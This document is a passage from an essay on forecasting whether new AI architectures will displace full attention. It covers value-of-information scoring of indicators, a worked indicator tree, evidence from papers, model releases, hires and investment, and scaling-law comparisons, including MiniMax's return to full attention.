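With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The maximum is the information gained by learning whether the claim is true, which equals the entropy of the starting probability, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Dividing VOI by H(P(C)) expresses it as a percentage of this maximum. The percentage can be compared across people with different starting probabilities, since someone who is already almost certain has little left to learn.

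Suppose a forecaster gives the claim a 20% chance and the indicator a 30% chance, and would raise the claim to 50% if the indicator happened. These numbers fix the probability of the claim without the indicator, because the two branches have to average out to 20%:

P(C|not I) = (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.50) / 0.70 ≈ 0.071.

The divergences are D(0.50, 0.20) ≈ 0.322 and D(0.071, 0.20) ≈ 0.094, so

VOI ≈ 0.30 × 0.322 + 0.70 × 0.094 ≈ 0.162 bits.

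An indicator could provide at most H(0.20) ≈ 0.722 bits, and this one provides about 22% of that. About two-fifths of its value comes from cases where the indicator event does not occur, so a forecaster who revises only when it occurs will lose that part.

Now compare an indicator that would raise the claim to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening:

| | Likely indicator | Dramatic indicator |
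|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 30% | 1% |
| Claim if it happens | 50% | 90% |
| Claim if it doesn't | 7.1% | 19.3% |
| Likelihood ratio if it happens | 4 | 36 |
| Value of information | 0.162 bits | 0.017 bits |
| Share of the maximum | 22% | 2.3% |

The dramatic indicator would be much stronger evidence if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, so it is worth only about a tenth as much. Likelihood ratios are the right tool for updating once something has happened, but they are a poor guide to what to watch. McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events even with the 10% minimum. The researchers thought their interview technique might have encouraged this.

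*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) expresses the same quantity as the expected fall in entropy, H(P(C)) − P(I) H(P(C|I)) − P(not I) H(P(C|not I)). The two versions agree only if the average of P(C|I) and P(C|not I), weighted by the probability of each branch, equals the starting probability, which often isn't true of people's answers. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), Molly, a Metaculus employee, describes someone who starts at 10%, thinks through one indicator, and finds that the answers imply 13%. Molly considers such a shift useful because thinking about the indicator has clarified the person's view, but the forecaster should then settle on a new starting probability before comparing indicators. The post's code labels its results as bits but uses base-10 logarithms, so they are about 3.3 times too small.

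### Did the interviews produce better indicators?

For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

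The best 2030 question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or travel. It scored 3.55% of the maximum. The best platform question was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, and it scored 0.28%. Another, about language models playing chess, scored 0.00%. The low platform scores are unsurprising, since people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and few of those are meant as evidence about something else.

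The ninefold difference probably overstates what the interviews achieved. The researchers had used the superforecasters' quick ratings to choose among the 75 interview questions, but chose the platform questions mainly by popularity. A fairer test would have filtered a large set of platform questions the same way. The averages also depend on very few people. One enthusiastic respondent substantially raised the score of the top 2030 question, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it.

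The quick filter was unreliable as well. One of the two questions that the researchers had first dropped, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffective response, received the highest score, 6.34%. They had also asked colleagues to guess which questions the experts would find informative, and those guesses predicted the experts' answers only weakly.

Experts and superforecasters rated some indicators very differently. For the experts, who put the risk of extinction at about 17% on average, the most informative question was whether a demonstrably safe artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. It scored 14.7% of the maximum for them, but 0.37% for the superforecasters, who put the risk at about 0.25% on average. An indicator's value therefore depends on a person's view of the world. Someone choosing indicators for the Frankle–Rush wager would need ratings from people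 on both sides of it.

Interviewing 24 people and writing 75 questions takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with recent news. For each question, the models proposed an indicator that would resolve within a given 30-day window. The researchers measured how far the market price moved around the time the indicator resolved.

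The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the moment with the largest price movement, which nobody could have picked in advance. Only three models did significantly better than random timing. Newer models would probably do better, since scores correlated closely with general capability, but these results support using a model to draft a list that people then check.

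### A tree for the displacement of full attention

A tree needs a claim that someone can settle. One such claim is that at least three of the five highest-scoring open-weight models on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2030, counting one per developer, will have no layer that compares each token with every earlier one. An indexer that scores all earlier tokens counts as making that comparison, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would still count as using full attention. The probabilities below, starting with 20% for the claim, are placeholders that show how the tree works.

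| Deadline | Indicator | Chance | Claim if yes | Claim if no | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | **Parity study:** an outside group finds that a model without full comparison retrieves facts from million-token texts as well as a full-attention model of the same size and training | 40% | 28% | 15% | 3% |
| 31 December 2027 | **Retreat:** a developer whose main model is a hybrid goes back to full attention in every layer, as MiniMax did | 30% | 10% | 24% | 3% |
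| 30 June 2028 | **Strong release:** a developer releases a model without full comparison that scores within five index points of the best open-weight model | 30% | 50% | 7% | 22% |
| 30 June 2029 | **Second adopter:** that developer keeps the design in its next main model, and another developer adopts it | 15% | 80% | 9% | 32% |

The strong release, the indicator from the worked example, would raise the claim's probability from 20% to 50%. There is then a 50% chance that a second company adopts the design, which would raise the probability to 80%. If no other company adopts it, the probability falls back to 20%, because a design that only one company uses has not displaced anything.

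The percentages in the last column can't be added up, because some indicators provide overlapping information. The strong release and the second adopter are worth 22% and 32% separately, but only 34% together. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no for four of their best questions. Judging that many combinations is a lot of work, so a short tree might combine only the two strongest indicators.

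The second adopter scores highest, but it would come a year after the strong release. The formula has no term for time, so a signal doesn't score higher for coming early. A company deciding which chips to order for 2029 might reasonably prefer the earlier, weaker signal.

An indicator can lower the probability as well as raise it, and the direction isn't always obvious. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the extinction study, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why experts expected a "warning shot" from AI to mean more risk, when it might lead governments to act. The institute replied that in another of its studies, which involved many of the same people, a differently worded warning shot had lowered the estimated risk. Structural predictions can raise the same problem. A popular service that handles ten-million-token texts could be evidence that customers want attention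 that takes less computation, or that full attention can handle texts that long. The forecaster should decide in advance which interpretation to use, or drop the indicator.

### Indicators that look better than they are

The easiest way to get a high score is to choose an indicator that repeats the claim. "Three of the five leading models have no full attention in November 2030" would score nearly 100% of the maximum but be almost useless as a warning. Molly's rule bans any indicator whose criteria overlap with the claim's. The second-adopter indicator comes close to breaking this rule, because it already includes two of the three developers that the claim requires.

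A definition can cause the same problem less visibly. If the judge decided that an indexer does not count as full comparison, K3.1 Pro might satisfy the strong release at once, and the probability would jump only because of how a term was interpreted. Causal maps have this weakness too. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some of their milestones, such as representation and variable binding, seem closely related, so an arrow between two of them may reflect only similar definitions.

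Other indicators are real events that come too late. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders on Polymarket bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. In the study by Dai and colleagues, one model's indicator was that police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was that a suspect would be both arrested and charged. Police arrested two people on 25 October, and the price moved by the equivalent of 0.135 bits. When the charges came four days later, the market had already reacted, and the price moved by only 0.002 bits.

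A published configuration file is a late indicator of a new architecture, since it often confirms what the developer announced weeks before. But the earliest signs can be less useful for forecasting. GPT-5.4 often proposed indicators based on announcements and statements of intent. These coincided with price movements, but knowing how they turned out did little to improve other models' forecasts. A good compromise is an early event that is expensive to fake, such as a company training its main model with the new design.

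There may also be no delay between a canary and the change it warns of. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that their method assumes some delay between milestones, and that a canary could set off very rapid progress. In computer vision, most teams in the ImageNet competition had switched to deep networks within about a year of AlexNet's win.

The last weakness is that a tree records what forecasters say they would believe if something happened, which may not be what they believe when it does. In experiments, Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) found that people underestimate how informative a hypothetical signal is, so updates stated in advance may be too small. McCaslin and colleagues add that some of their superforecasters at first gave logically impossible answers, and that nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are.

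People also tend to change their forecasts too little when the news arrives. The psychologist Philip Tetlock divided political experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, reports that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their forecasts by about 59% of the amount their earlier answers required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In the worked example, where the indicator should raise the claim's probability from 20% to 50%, a typical fox would raise it to about 38% and a typical hedgehog to about 26%.

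AI forecasters make a related mistake. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models forecast events in simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game, and then told them one fact about what happened next. The researchers replayed each game 1,000 times to measure how much that fact should have changed the forecasts. When it should have changed a forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average across all the questions, their revised forecasts were no better than their original ones. The models ran at low reasoning settings, which may have made the results worse.

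A forecaster can guard against this by writing down the updated probability for each branch and the reason for it, then using the probability for the branch that occurs as the default when the indicator resolves. The forecaster may sometimes be right to depart from that default, because other things will have changed in the meantime, but should say what changed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. For the tree on full attention, the first such check could come in July 2027.

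## Signals from research, adoption and hiring

Most of the indicators in the tree above appear late in the adoption of a new design. The design usually appears first in research papers and then in a small open model. Programmers then add it to shared software, a company uses it in a flagship model, and competitors copy it. Each step tends to cost more than the one before, so later signals are stronger evidence but give less warning.

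The management scholar Igor Ansoff wrote about this trade-off in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975). A weak signal is early information too vague for a company to work out what will happen or how to respond. A company that waits for something clearer may run out of time, so Ansoff advised managers to respond in stages. A cloud provider that notices a promising paper on linear attention might ask one engineer to follow the subject, and change its chip orders only when a large customer adopts the design. This is sensible planning advice, but a forecaster also needs to know how often weak signals are not followed by a major change.

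### Papers

The number of papers on an idea measures researchers' interest in it. Deciding which growing subjects count as emerging technologies is harder. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, found no consensus on what the term means and proposed five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) cites one alternative definition that includes untapped market potential and another that replaces prominent impact with scientific impact.

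Growth is the easiest of these to measure. Impact takes longer, because citations accumulate over years and commercial use may come later still. Coherence was hard to measure for linear attention, because researchers published closely related work under several names, and anyone who searched for only one name would have underestimated the amount of work.

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), whose teams wrote software to scan papers and patents for technical fields that were about to grow. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) tested their own method against the programme's benchmarks in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*. They sorted papers into small research communities and predicted which would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years.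 Across hundreds of thousands of forecasts, the method beat the benchmarks in six of nine major fields of science and met them in 10 of 11 computing disciplines.

So publication data can help to predict what researchers will write about. A structural claim also needs evidence that companies adopted what the papers described, which the test did not measure. In AI, researchers can easily publish on a method that companies don't adopt, since an academic group can write about a new kind of layer after training a small model, while a company has to risk a large training run to use it.

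### From a small model to a flagship

Papers can also come too early to help with timing. Katharopoulos and colleagues described linear attention in 2020. *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early form of sparse attention. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) described passing each token through the same layer several times, which engineers now call looping. The table follows the three ideas to 2026. Most of its dates come from the LLM Architecture Gallery, a public collection of diagrams and fact sheets that Raschka maintains.

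| Design | Early paper | Small open model | Large model | Use by other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (Kimi Delta Attention) | 2020 | Kimi Linear, October 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Upstage, July 2026; InclusionAI and Z.ai, August 2026 |
| Sparse attention (DeepSeek's version) | 2019 | None in the gallery | DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | Z.ai, February 2026; Tencent, August 2026 |
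| Looping | 2018 | Ouro-Thinking, October 2025 | OpenAI's Astra, September 2026 (press reports) | BOSS Zhipin, July 2026 |

The papers came six to eight years before the large models, and the small models came about nine or ten months before them. But the order isn't fixed. Upstage, a Korean company, released a model with Kimi Delta Attention five days before Moonshot published K3's weights. The table covers only three ideas that succeeded and leaves out the many papers that led nowhere.

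A small open model is evidence that a design works outside a paper's experiments. Raschka's gallery includes four from 2025 in which most or all of the layers that move information between tokens are linear or recurrent: Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear, Nemotron 3 Nano and xLSTM 7B. The developers of the first three put the design into a much larger model within nine months, while the gallery has no larger successor to xLSTM. The true success rate is probably far lower than three in four, because Raschka had more reason to include small models that turned out to matter. The gallery also leaves out MiniMax's M1, whose linear attention the company soon abandoned.

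Software support measures whether engineers have written code that runs the design at a useful speed. Without such code, a layer that needs less arithmetic than full attention can still be slower in practice. The code usually arrives close to a model's release, sometimes a few days earlier, so it gives little warning, but it does show the design in detail. Raschka (2026), in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, writes that papers on open-weight models from industry are often less detailed than they used to be, which makes the published weights and code more important. Support is a poor predictor of wide adoption. Hugging Face, which runs the most popular library for such models, added the recurrent design RWKV in 2023 and Mamba in 2024, and neither replaced the transformer.

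Adoption in a flagship model is much stronger evidence because a failure would be expensive. But outsiders often have to rely on press reports to learn how closed models work. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", another name for looping, in part of its forthcoming Astra model. Raschka replied that the journalist who had reported the technique for The Information might have misunderstood the technique or meant something else.

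If the reports are right, OpenAI's flagship now uses looped layers. A count of attention types would miss this change, since a looped layer can use full attention on every pass. The change also would not settle the *AI 2027* prediction about reasoning in vectors. As Raschka explains, the extra computation happens before the model produces its next token, whereas the prediction requires a late layer's output to reach an early layer at the following step.

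Adoption by a competitor is the strongest of these signals and usually the last to appear. Z.ai had no obvious reason to promote Moonshot's work, yet 34 of the 45 main layers in its GLM-5.3-Flash use Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's form of linear attention. Even this signal can mislead if the competitor is only experimenting. Z.ai may be doing that, since GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2, which it released two months earlier without linear layers, has 744 billion.

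### Counting releases

On 5 September 2026 the gallery contained 102 models. Raschka reserves "hybrid" for models that combine attention with linear-attention, state-space or convolution layers, and the count below uses the same definition. Attention-only models are split into two columns because many of them limit some layers to a window of nearby tokens or a selection of earlier ones.

| Release date | Models | Full attention in every layer | Some windowed or sparse attention | Hybrid | No attention |
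|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 7 | 7 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| January–March 2025 | 4 | 2 (50%) | 1 (25%) | 0 | 1 (25%) |
| April–June 2025 | 8 | 7 (88%) | 1 (12%) | 0 | 0 |
| July–September 2025 | 9 | 5 (56%) | 3 (33%) | 1 (11%) | 0 |
| October–December 2025 | 11 | 5 (45%) | 4 (36%) | 2 (18%) | 0 |
| January–March 2026 | 16 | 8 (50%) | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) | 0 |
| April–June 2026 | 29 | 6 (21%) | 16 (55%) | 7 (24%) | 0 |
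| 1 July–5 September 2026 | 18 | 2 (11%) | 6 (33%) | 10 (56%) | 0 |
| Total | 102 | 42 (41%) | 35 (34%) | 24 (24%) | 1 (1%) |

As a useful check, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* tallies 101 of these models and lists 15 with linear attention and seven with Mamba or similar layers. Removing xLSTM, which has no attention, and adding three convolution hybrids from Liquid AI gives the same 24.

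The hybrid share rose from zero in early 2025 to more than half in the summer of 2026. Over the same period, models with full attention in every layer went from being the usual choice to being rare. Windowed and sparse attention explain much of that decline, so comparing only "transformers" with "hybrids" would miss much of the change.

Some developers release far more models than others, which could distort the share of hybrids. Counting only each developer's latest model leaves 39, of which 10 (26%) are hybrids, close to the 24% in the full set. But some of the 39 are old, such as Microsoft's Phi-4 from December 2024. Among the 16 developers that released a model after 1 July 2026, nine (56%) chose a hybrid for their latest, so prolific companies did not cause the summer's high figure.

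Size makes little difference to the share of hybrids over the whole period. Of the 19 models with at least 500 billion parameters, four (21%) are hybrids: two versions of InclusionAI's Ling, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3. Only three models of that size came out between 1 July and 5 September, and K3 was the only hybrid. Three models are too few to tell whether the largest models are following the recent trend.

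The cut-off date matters more. Six more models in the gallery came out between 6 and 30 September, and only Ember-1, which Fireworks AI made by training K3 further, was a hybrid. Including them lowers the quarter's hybrid share from 56% to 46%. That is still a large increase from 24%, but a forecaster who stopped counting on 5 September would have reported a hybrid majority that no longer held by the end of the month.

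The count also provides little evidence about the claim in the tree, which requires leading models to drop full comparison altogether. Most of the 24 hybrids still have some full-attention layers. GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use sparse attention instead, but their indexers count as full comparison under the claim. xLSTM 7B, released in March 2025, is the only model in the gallery with no attention of any kind. The trend is good evidence that developers are using full attention in fewer layers, but much weaker evidence that they will stop using it altogether.

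### Biases in the count

The gallery is one person's selection. In *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka describes drawing the diagrams while working through new model reports and starting the collection with figures from articles. An unusual design gives a writer more to explain than another standard transformer does, so the gallery probably overrepresents hybrids.

News may also affect which models the gallery includes. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026), Ouro-Thinking was added on 3 September 2026, ten months after its release and on the day of Fortune's article about Astra. xLSTM 7B had been added a year after its release. The changelog begins only in March 2026, which may be why the gallery has 29 models from spring 2026 and only eight from spring 2025. If Raschka mostly went back for models that later seemed interesting, the models from the early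 quarters were chosen differently from those in the later ones.

The gallery includes no closed models, so the count can't settle a bet about the strongest systems. It has nothing from Anthropic, and its only OpenAI models are GPT-2 and the two open-weight models of August 2025.

Derived models are another problem, because their makers didn't necessarily choose the architecture. BTL-3, for example, is a small set of additional parameters for Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Ornith 1.5 has the same layout as another Qwen3.6 model, and Cisco's Antares builds on an IBM network. Without these three, eight of the summer's remaining 15 models are hybrids (53%), so the effect is small here. Soofi S copies the design of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano exactly, but it should stay in the count because the SOOFI consortium did its own training, on 26.68 trillion tokens, and could have picked a different design.

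A count of releases also gives the same weight to a model with millions of users and one with a hundred. In February 2026, MiniMax M2.5, which has full attention in every layer, was far more popular than GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Raschka (2026) warns in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenRouter's figures are biased because many people go directly to a model's maker. Even without this bias, usage would reflect what customers will accept at a given price, while a new release reflects what engineers believed when they began training.

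### A famous hire

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer and a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, announced on 17 June 2026 that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and a team of his researchers back from his start-up, Character.AI (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*).

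Noam Shazeer leads architecture research at OpenAI. *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, presents his move as the transformer's founder joining the search for what comes next. But according to 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, he will continue to develop the existing architecture as well as explore new ones.

Both duties would make sense whether or not the transformer is about to be replaced. Shazeer was also an early promoter of mixture-of-experts and helped run Gemini's training, so any large AI company would have wanted him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hoped for about ten years to work with him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

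Suppose OpenAI had a 15% chance of making such a hire this year if the claim in the tree is true, and a 12% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which would raise a probability of 20% to about 24%, though even this small increase may be too large.

In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion for a team and a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, then put Shazeer to work on Gemini. The payment suggests how much companies will spend on a few researchers, but it doesn't indicate which architecture they expect to win, so it should not affect the estimate.

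A hire would be more informative if the job had only one purpose. If OpenAI had moved half of its pre-training staff to a project on models without attention, for example, it would have delayed its other models. A forecaster is unlikely to hear about such a decision directly, but job advertisements and researchers' later papers may give some idea of how a company divides its effort.

### Investors and sellers

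Several start-ups are working on alternatives to the transformer. Liquid AI grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a different kind of neural network, and in December 2024 it raised $250 million in a round led by the chip maker AMD. NXAI, an Austrian company, developed xLSTM. Pathway is working on a design called Dragon Hatchling.

Investment in companies developing alternatives to the transformer is weaker evidence of a coming change than the sums suggest, because an investor does not need to think that the design will probably succeed. Suppose a fund pays $50 million for a fifth of a start-up that will be worth $5 billion if its design succeeds and nothing if it fails. The fund's share would be worth $1 billion, so it breaks even if the chance of success is 5%. An outsider can therefore infer only that the fund put the chance above 5%, and the fund may still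 expect the transformer to stay. Investors have also backed companies that depend on the transformer. In 2024 they put $120 million into Etched, which was designing a chip that runs only transformers.

The models the start-ups build can be more informative than the money they raise. Liquid AI has strong reasons to do without attention, yet its LFM2.5 model with 1.2 billion parameters has six attention layers alongside ten convolution layers. This is slight evidence against the claim that developers will soon abandon attention.

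Statements by people selling an alternative are weaker evidence still. In May 2026 Pathway staged a public debate about the future of AI architectures. A company selling an alternative benefits when its audience doubts the transformer, whether or not the doubts are justified. If there were a 99% chance of it holding such an event when the transformer was about to be replaced and a 97% chance when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be 1.02, and a forecaster who had put the probability of replacement at 20% would raise it to about 20.3%. The same reasoning applies when a company that has spent billions on transformers declares that they have no limits.

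Sellers can be right. If someone at a debate presents a measurement that deserves attention, the forecaster should update on it after checking whether anyone outside the company has repeated it. A seller's statement carries weight when it goes against the seller's interest. MiniMax had promoted linear attention, so its return to full attention was more informative than statements in favour of either design.

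### Costly commitments

If a company trains its main model with a new design and the design fails, it loses the money it spent and falls months behind its competitors, so it usually tests the design on smaller models first. Outsiders rarely see those tests, but they can infer from the company's decision that the results were good. That is why a strong release without full comparison had a likelihood ratio of 4 in the tree. The probabilities for the second adopter imply a ratio of 16, because another company would have run its own tests and would normally prefer its own invention.

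Commitments can still fail, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did. The government could continue with it because the project did not depend on customers. A company under commercial pressure tends to correct a mistake sooner, as MiniMax did when it returned to full attention within months. But in June 2026 it released M3, which uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. This was a different substitute for full attention from the one MiniMax had rejected, and a forecaster who had assumed the return to full attention was permanent would have been wrong within eight months.

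Several commitments may also rest on the same evidence. Upstage, InclusionAI and Z.ai all released models with Kimi Delta Attention between 22 July and 26 August 2026. If each release had a likelihood ratio of 3 and the three decisions were independent, the combined ratio would be 27. But all three companies could read Moonshot's results from October 2025, and an error in those results could have misled all of them. If the later two releases have a ratio of only 1.5 each, the combined ratio is about 7. It should be higher if the companies published their own comparisons, which would show that they had not simply trusted Moonshot.

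## Comparing a new architecture with the old one

Moonshot's results for Kimi Delta Attention came from a matched comparison, in which a team trains models that differ only in architecture and compares their performance. The usual measure is the loss, or how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Most papers that propose a new design include a matched comparison, but some of these comparisons are less well matched than they look.

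### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison uses the same training data, compute, number of parameters and tuning effort for both architectures. Data is the simplest to match. If the new model was trained on better text, nobody can tell how much of its improvement came from its architecture.

Matching compute and parameters at the same time is harder. Gated DeltaNet, the form of linear attention in Qwen3-Next, needs more parameters than ordinary attention in a layer of the same shape. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made the layers of their largest model slightly smaller, which left it with 7.0 billion parameters against 6.8 billion for the old design. In their smaller experiments, they kept the shape, let the parameter counts differ, and compared the models by compute.

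Researchers usually count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Fewer FLOP do not always mean less time or money, because a chip can spend much of its time waiting for data from memory.

Tuning effort is the hardest of the four to check. Developers have spent years finding good settings for transformers, which puts a new design at a disadvantage. But the comparison favors the new design if its inventors tune it carefully and copy the baseline's settings from an old paper. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, show how much copied settings can matter. They trained a small LSTM, the standard type of recurrent network before the transformer. Its best loss was 6.5 with the settings that a 2017 paper recommended for dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training), and 5.9 without dropout.

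### Lower curves and steeper curves

A single matched comparison describes two designs at one size. To predict what will happen at larger sizes, researchers train each design at several and fit a scaling law, such as

L = E + A·C^(−α),

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as compute grows, and α determines how fast. With an α of 0.10, ten times as much compute removes about 21% of it.

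A new design can improve on the old one by lowering A or raising α. In the invented example below, C is in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP and E is 1.70. The old design has A = 1.00 and α = 0.10. One rival lowers A to 0.90, and the other raises α to 0.12 but also raises A to 1.10, which is worse. The last two columns give the compute the old design would need to match each rival, as a multiple of the compute that rival used.

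| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, old design | Loss, lower A | Loss, higher α | Old design's compute to match lower A | Old design's compute to match higher α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.70 | 2.60 | 2.80 | 2.9× | 0.4× |
| 10²⁰ | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.33 | 2.9× | 1.0× |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.9× | 2.4× |
| 10²⁴ | 1.95 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 2.9× | 6.1× |
| 10²⁶ | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 2.9× | 15× |

The design with the lower A saves the same proportion of compute at every size. The design with the higher α starts behind, but overtakes the old design at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the lower-A design at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. A laboratory that stopped testing at 10²⁰ FLOP would pick the lower-A design, which would be the wrong choice for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

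In the small tests, the high-α design's deficit shrinks from 0.10 to almost nothing between the first row and the second, which suggests that it could overtake the old design with more compute. But the crossing point is very sensitive to α. If the true value were 0.11 instead of 0.12, the new design would overtake the old one at about 10²² FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much compute.

### How the transformer's advantage grew with scale

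Gundlach and colleagues measured two curves with different slopes. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. With E set at 1.9 and C in FLOP, the transformer's curve had A = 86.2 and α = 0.093, and the LSTM's had A = 39.7 and α = 0.067.

By these figures, the LSTM and transformer curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the smallest amount of compute in the fit. If the curves hold that far down, the LSTM would have done better in an experiment below the crossing point. Within the tested range, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

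Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the improvements they tested, such as new activation functions, made training less than twice as efficient. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency gain for the modern transformer over the LSTM at small scale, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

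Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Because gains multiply, they measured shares on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88% of the total. Both changes save more as compute grows.

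The 2023 figure extrapolates a long way, from training runs that used at most roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by their parameter and token counts, to one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grew with scale is much more reliable than any of the large multiples.

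Forecasters who rely on small experiments can therefore miss an important new architecture. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Only companies that can afford large tests would find them, and those companies may not publish what they learn.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax had the opposite problem, a design that looked good in small tests and worse in large ones. Its MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, M2's pre-training lead, Haohai Sun, recalls that this hybrid looked just as good as full attention on the leading benchmarks of the time (MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench). The company's small hybrids had also looked just as good.

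At larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to find one fact and use it to find the next. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that a hybrid block with a single full-attention layer, however many recurrent layers it has, needs capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size to chain look-ups this way. Real models stack many blocks, so the proof makes a deficit plausible but doesn't predict how large it will be.

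The MiniMax team built proxy metrics, tests that need less computing and are meant to predict the weakness. They adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on these tests, but did not know whether the proxies would still predict real performance in a larger model. "Who knows. We haven't run those experiments yet," Sun writes. Harder tasks also need far more computing before a difference between two designs becomes statistically clear, which is a problem for a team that is studying more efficient attention because computing is limited.

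Software was the other obstacle. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs leave chips waiting for memory even during training. Three problems also remained in serving the model to customers:

- Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding when the system stored its running memory in fewer bits. MiniMax had already run into serious precision problems during M1's reinforcement learning.
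- A new design has to reuse stored results when a request repeats the beginning of an earlier one, which happens constantly in conversations.
- It also has to support speculative decoding, in which a cheap component drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.

Sun thought all three were solvable. MiniMax nevertheless released M2 in October 2025 with full attention in all 62 layers.

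Sun gives no scores for the linear hybrid's deficit. The detailed numbers in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, are for a different substitute, sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to nearby tokens. The table shows some of these numbers, and its last three rows are results after fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with sliding windows |
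|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translation from instructions in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

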